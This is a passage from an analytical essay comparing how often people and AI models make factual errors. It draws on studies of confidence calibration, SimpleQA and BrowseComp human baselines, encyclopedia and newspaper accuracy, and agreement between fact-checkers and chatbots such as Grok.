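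The causes may also differ. Proposed motives for over-claiming include narcissism and wanting to look good to others, neither of which obviously explains a model's output. A mistaken feeling of familiarity is a more promising link. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* suggests that a feeling of knowledge could cause both over-claiming and overconfidence, which were moderately correlated in its data. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments on models are at least loosely similar, since they made a model invent details by changing the patterns that signal whether it recognises a name. However, no single theory fully explains over-claiming in people, so the similarity doesn't show that the same process causes both.

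### Confidence before and after a test

A wrong answer does less harm if the person giving it can tell that it may be wrong. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and chatbots can judge their own performance. In one of its five experiments, 110 Americans answered 22 trivia questions, and four chatbots each answered them 100 times. Every question asked whether a number was higher or lower than a given value, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 major-league season.

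Participants predicted their score after a short practice round and estimated it again at the end:

| Who answered | Right answers out of 22 | Predicted beforehand | Estimated afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

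People predicted their average score almost perfectly at first, but their final estimate was too low, below the 11 that coin-tossing would give. GPT-4o and Gemini overestimated their scores both times, and Gemini's estimate became less accurate. Both Claude models' estimates ended up closer to their true scores.

In this experiment the Claude models improved and the people didn't, so Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* oversimplifies the research when it says that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations. That summary fits two of the other experiments better. In a drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than 1 on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14 right. People predicted 13.1, identified 12.4 and then estimated 12.9. In a quiz of 30 questions about an unnamed university, people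 predicted 18.0, got 15.5 right and estimated 16.7 afterwards. GPT-4o predicted 22.7, got 16.3 right and then estimated 22.9.

A person or chatbot can estimate their total score well but still be poor at judging which answers are right. Cash and colleagues measured this judgement with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the trivia experiment, people scored 0.50 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65. In the drawing game, people scored 0.79 and the chatbots did about as well.

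People's confidence was therefore useful when they could see whether a sketch resembled anything, but not when they had to guess at statistics. The German students' results suggest that it is more useful for ordinary facts. Across the 356 questions, the students' average confidence on a question had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of them who got it right. Much of the value of human confidence may come from knowing when nothing comes to mind. People could not use that knowledge on Cash and colleagues' trivia questions, because they had to pick one of two options.

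The trivia in these experiments covered familiar subjects such as sport and video games, not rare entities. The chatbots were the free versions available between 2023 and early 2025, so their results don't show how accurate current assistants are.

### Do models hallucinate less than people?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that he suspected "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans", but "in more surprising ways". He was answering a question from TechCrunch at the company's first developer conference, and said the answer "really depends how you measure it". BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans* reprints his reply. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, he supported his view by pointing out that people in politics, the media and other professions make mistakes too.

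He offered this as a suspicion, and the public reports contain no data to test it. Business Today (2025) goes further, reporting that Claude 3.5 had outperformed people on factual quizzes in internal tests, but it gives no questions, scores or number of participants. The article is from May, yet it attributes related remarks to VivaTech, a Paris technology fair that took place in June that year. The article is too doubtful to count as evidence.

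Amodei is right that the answer depends on the measure, and his suggestion that models make fewer mistakes than people is probably correct when both answer the same general-knowledge questions from memory. GPT-4o was wrong on about 5% of the Japanese quiz questions when it saw them in full, and the German students were wrong on about 23% of theirs. The questions and conditions differ, but it is hard to believe that the students would have made fewer mistakes than a leading 2025 model on either set.

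The evidence doesn't show whether people answering from memory make more false statements about rare entities than AI models do. Suppose someone answers 100 questions about obscure films, villages and officials, and knows 2 of the answers. They would get about 35 wrong if they guessed as often as the German students did, but about 5 wrong if they guessed on only 5% of the questions they couldn't answer. The four late-2026 models discussed earlier gave wrong answers to between 2% and 22% of AA-Omniscience questions. So a person could plausibly make more false statements than any of these models, or fewer than most of them, while knowing far less than all of them.

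The lower figure seems more likely for a name that means nothing to the person. Guessing that Baghdad is in Afghanistan takes some vague knowledge of both, but few people have even a vague idea of who directed a film they have never heard of. People would probably guess more often when the name offers a clue, as a village's Spanish-sounding name does. This is speculation, but a fairly simple experiment could test it. Researchers could ask models and supervised people without phones the same questions about entities at several levels of popularity. Both groups would need the same option to decline and the same penalty for a wrong answer.

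Such an experiment would still miss an advantage people have in ordinary life, where others choose whom to ask. Someone who wants to know when a Colombian village was founded can ask a resident, who may well know. People can also steer a conversation towards what they know, whereas an assistant gets questions about everything. Comparing false statements per hour of normal conversation could therefore favour people more than a quiz does, but nobody seems to have made that comparison.

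Amodei's remark about surprising errors has some support. In the Japanese quiz, 67% of players correctly answered "lantern" when asked which portable light takes its name from the Ancient Greek for "torch", but GPT-4o often answered "torch". In Cash and colleagues' trivia experiment, the questions that were hard for people did not reliably match those that were hard for any of the chatbots, while most pairs of chatbots had trouble with similar questions. In the drawing game and the university quiz, however, people and chatbots had trouble with many of the same items.

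Surprising errors are harder to catch because people are used to judging other people. If a friend knows the diameter of a monument in India, we reasonably expect them to know what a lantern is. A friend who is guessing will also often hesitate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, with the models' usual explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length added no accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording of each explanation to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

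## People working with sources

People make far fewer mistakes when they can look things up than when they answer from memory. In a check of SimpleQA, a person with web access made clear mistakes on about 1% of the questions. That check was easier than it sounds, because other people had already found and agreed on the answers. People fail most searches designed to be hard, and the best models with search do as well or better. Encyclopedias and newspapers also contain more errors than many readers expect.

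### The 94.4% figure

After two paid workers, whom OpenAI calls trainers, had agreed on the answer to every SimpleQA question, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer a random 1,000 of them. The third trainer's answers matched the key 94.4% of the time. The researchers then examined each of the 56 mismatches:

| Cause | Questions |
| --- | --- |
| The automatic grader marked a right answer wrong | 15 |
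| The trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
| The trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or its answer key was faulty | 28 |

Only 13 of these are clearly the trainer's own mistakes. Without the 28 faulty questions and the grader's errors, the trainer got 959 of 972 right, or 98.7%.

The 13 were mostly careless slips, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found similar slips when people answered questions from collections of documents. Some overlooked a negation, mixed up dates, or mistook the person who signed a document for the one who approved it. These errors almost disappeared when people were looking at the right part of the document.

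The 98.7% probably overstates how well people do on obscure facts, because OpenAI had removed the questions on which the first two trainers disagreed. Suppose writers draft 1,000 questions. Everyone gets 800 right, and each person has a 50% chance on each of the other 200. One person would get about 90% of the drafts right, but two people would both answer only about 50 of the hard 200 correctly. If their wrong answers never match, the finished test has about 850 questions, and a third person gets about 825 right, or 97%.

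The selection also worked against the models, since OpenAI kept mostly questions that its own models had got wrong.

Some leaderboards nevertheless list the 94.4% as a human score beside the scores of models answering from memory. Steel.dev's *SimpleQA* gives a "Human score" of about 94%, compared with 62.5% for GPT-4.5 and 49.4% for o3. The trainers could browse the web, so their score doesn't show that people know more obscure facts than models do. A person without a browser would probably get almost none of these questions right. Steel.dev also lists o3 as the top model with about 97%, nearly twice its other o3 score. The higher score probably comes from a run with search.

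GPT-5 with search is a fairer comparison, and its 95.1% on SimpleQA is within sampling error of the trainer's 94.4%.

### Hard searches

Searching is fairly easy when a question names its subject, but the questions in BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 that OpenAI released in 2025, give only indirect clues. One question describes a learning institution through events it held in 2002 and 2003 and asks for its name. *LakeQA* (2026) explains that the question writers started with a fact and added clues until only that fact fitted. They checked that a few simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that the models of the time couldn't find it. The writers made a question harder if another person could answer it within ten minutes.

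OpenAI's trainers attempted nearly all of the questions without AI help. They gave up on 71% after two hours, and 86% of the answers they gave matched the answer key. So they got about 25% of the questions right and about 4% wrong.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) repeated this test with other people and added 335 questions, each depending on an obscure event from the previous 90 days. One question is to name a little-known program with a security flaw, using clues about its name and its Canadian developer. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) gave four native Korean speakers a similar test with questions about Korea.

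*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had people fill in large tables instead, each working alone. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, which takes 533 rows. The item score in the table below gives partial credit for each cell.

The newest model scores here come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for BrowseComp, and from OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026).

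| Test | Conditions for people | People | Model with search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp (repeat test) | Web search, at least two hours before giving up | 30% | 91.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *LiveBrowseComp* | Web search, at least two hours before giving up | 31% | 43.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| K-BrowseComp, 60 questions | 30 minutes, no AI | 15% | 43.3% (GPT-5.5) |
| WideSearch, complete tables | No time limit, any tools | 20% | 21.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
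| WideSearch, item score | No time limit, any tools | 82.4% | 84.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The gap between models and people on BrowseComp overstates how much better models are at searching. *LiveBrowseComp* found that one model, given four attempts, could answer 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions without any tools, so models may often need only to confirm a guess. On the paper's questions about recent events, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, GPT-5.4 got 43.2% of these right, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, while people did about equally well on both. Three of the 11 models did worse than people on the recent questions, even with search.

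Even this comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The researchers discarded any recent-events question that one of three people had solved within 30 minutes, which lowers the human score. But the test doesn't include models released later in 2026.

The choice of questions can also change the size of a model's lead. In the Korean test, half of the 60 questions came from people and half from an AI agent that was trying to make models fail. GPT-5.5 beat people 15 to 1 on the questions from people, but only 11 to 8 on those from the agent.

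When people failed these searches, they usually left the answer blank. The Korean speakers got 9 questions right, got 7 wrong and left 44 blank, so they were wrong on only 12% of all the questions but on 7 of the 16 they answered. A blank scored zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing couldn't have lowered their scores. Lee and colleagues compare the people with GPT-5.5 only on right answers, so the result doesn't show which would mislead a user more often.

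In the WideSearch results, a single person and a recent model scored about the same. The human result comes from 20 tables, of which people completed 4 perfectly, and some people may have used AI assistants, which the rules allowed. A table fails if one cell is wrong or missing. If each cell in a 1,000-cell table independently had a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole table would be perfect only 37% of the time. The item score is more informative, but it penalises omissions as well as errors, so it doesn't measure how often people or models enter something false.

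GPT-5.6 Sol was much faster than people, averaging 2.3 minutes per question, while people took 2.3 hours per table in a separate exercise by Wong and colleagues. The model used only excerpts from search results because it could not open full pages through OpenRouter.

Wong and colleagues say that several people who cross-check one another's work can score nearly 100%. This is plausible, but people working this way also produced the answer key, so the figure is not an independent measurement. *VeriWeb* (2025), another test of web research, puts human performance close to 100% because people wrote its answers. When its researchers gave five other people 12 minutes per task, scores ranged from 1 to 47, apparently depending on how hard the task was.

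Extra time may help people more than it helps models. In *MERRIN* (2026), five students answered 50 questions with ordinary web search. Their accuracy was clearly higher when the researchers also counted answers that took more than five minutes. AI agents gained very little from extra time.

For rare entities, SimpleQA is usually the more relevant of these tests. Someone who wants to know when a village was founded can normally type its name into a search engine and doesn't have to identify it from a list of clues.

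### Errors in published text

The FActScore study's test of DBpedia biographies compared Wikipedia text with Wikipedia, so it can't show how accurate encyclopedia entries are. Measuring that requires reviewers who can check an entry against independent knowledge of its subject.

In 2005, the journal *Nature* sent specialists pairs of science entries from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica, without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers reported 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia (about four per entry) and 123 in Britannica (about three per entry). They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia.

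Britannica published a long objection in 2006 and asked *Nature* to retract the article. It argued that many of the supposed errors were not errors, and that some of the texts were excerpts or didn't come from the encyclopedia. *Nature* stood by its work. The complaint about excerpts is sound, because a reviewer will find omissions in a shortened entry. Britannica was probably more accurate than its error count suggests, so its lead over Wikipedia may have been larger than reported. The objection gives less reason to doubt that reviewers found real mistakes in both encyclopedias.

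Four problems per entry is also different from a 4% error rate. If an entry makes 200 statements and four are false, its factual precision is 98%. Some of the problems *Nature* counted were omissions, which don't affect precision.

In his 2006 essay *Can History Be Open Source?*, the historian Roy Rosenzweig checked 25 Wikipedia biographies of figures from American history and found factual errors in four, most of them minor. He also found at least one error in the corresponding entries of American National Biography Online, which specialists write and edit. One historian's check of 25 entries is imprecise, but it suggests that careful human biographies mostly get their facts right and that even experts make occasional mistakes.

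Newspapers did much worse in a 2005 survey by Scott Maier, a journalism researcher. He sent stories from 14 American newspapers to people the reporters had cited as sources and asked them to point out any errors. The sources returned about 4,800 responses and found at least one error in 61% of local news and feature stories. Maier later found that newspapers published corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors.

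The 61% is a share of stories, so it can't be compared with the share of false claims in an assistant's answers. It also includes subjective complaints, such as a quotation out of context or a misleading emphasis, and sources may be sensitive about how a reporter portrays them. In these respects it resembles the BBC and EBU's finding of significant issues in 45% of AI answers about the news. But the sources could also catch mistakes that an outside checker would miss, such as a wrong age or job title, as Monperrus could when he marked AI biographies of himself.

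### Whether people make more errors about rare subjects

None of these studies compares human errors about famous subjects with human errors about obscure ones. *Nature* needed entries from both encyclopedias, which ruled out anything too obscure for Britannica. Maier's local stories are more relevant, since many of the people in them rarely appear in print, but his main result doesn't show whether reporters made fewer mistakes about well-known people. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the human scores on the two sets were 30% and 31%, but the researchers tried to make the sets equally hard, so the similar scores don't show that rarity makes no difference.

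Human error probably does rise with rarity. A mistake about a minor official may stay online for years, because fewer readers will notice and correct it than if it were about a president. People, like assistants, also find fewer sources to compare on obscure subjects. Slow searches seem to be less accurate too. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, people got 86% of questions right when they answered in under a minute, but 68% when they took more than ten minutes. The questions that took longer were presumably harder, though not necessarily about rarer things.

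People may be more accurate about some rare entities, because someone writing about a small village may live there or have spent years studying it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people working with sources are more or less accurate about rare entities overall, so there is no human measurement to compare with the steep decline in models' accuracy.

### Agreement among fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers, an obvious standard for accuracy, often disagree with one another. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* reports that fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time, while an early-2025 version of Grok, the chatbot on X, agreed with fact-checkers about 55% of the time.

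*@Grok Is This True?*, a preprint by Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), covers nearly 1.7 million fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025, but it compares the bots with human fact-checkers on only 100 of the posts. The Grok bot agreed with the humans' ratings 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly below the humans' 64.0% agreement with one another.

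Gavi's account leaves out a result that is more favourable to Grok. The researchers also tested versions of Grok through its developer interface. These agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, with no statistically significant difference. The study covered too few posts to prove that these versions were as good as the fact-checkers, but the result suggests that the bot's 55% partly reflects how X set it up.

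Agreement of 64% doesn't mean that fact-checkers are wrong 36% of the time, because many ratings are matters of degree. Stanford notes that PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so two people who find the same facts can still choose neighbouring labels. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other false, and the remaining 34% were milder disagreements like these.

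Fact-checkers may also interpret a vague post differently or find different evidence, as SAFE and the crowd annotators probably did. Two fact-checkers can also agree on a wrong rating because they relied on the same mistaken article.

A study that treats fact-checkers' ratings as the truth can make even a perfect model look inaccurate, because fact-checkers make mistakes. Suppose two fact-checkers label claims true or false, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 64% of the time and are right more often than not, p is about 76%. A model that never made a mistake would then agree with each of them only about 76% of the time, so the study would give it an error rate of about 24%.

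The requests on X were mainly about politics, economics and current events, which leave a lot of room for judgement. People agree much more often about the plain facts in a biography, and FActScore's checkers agreed 88–96% of the time.
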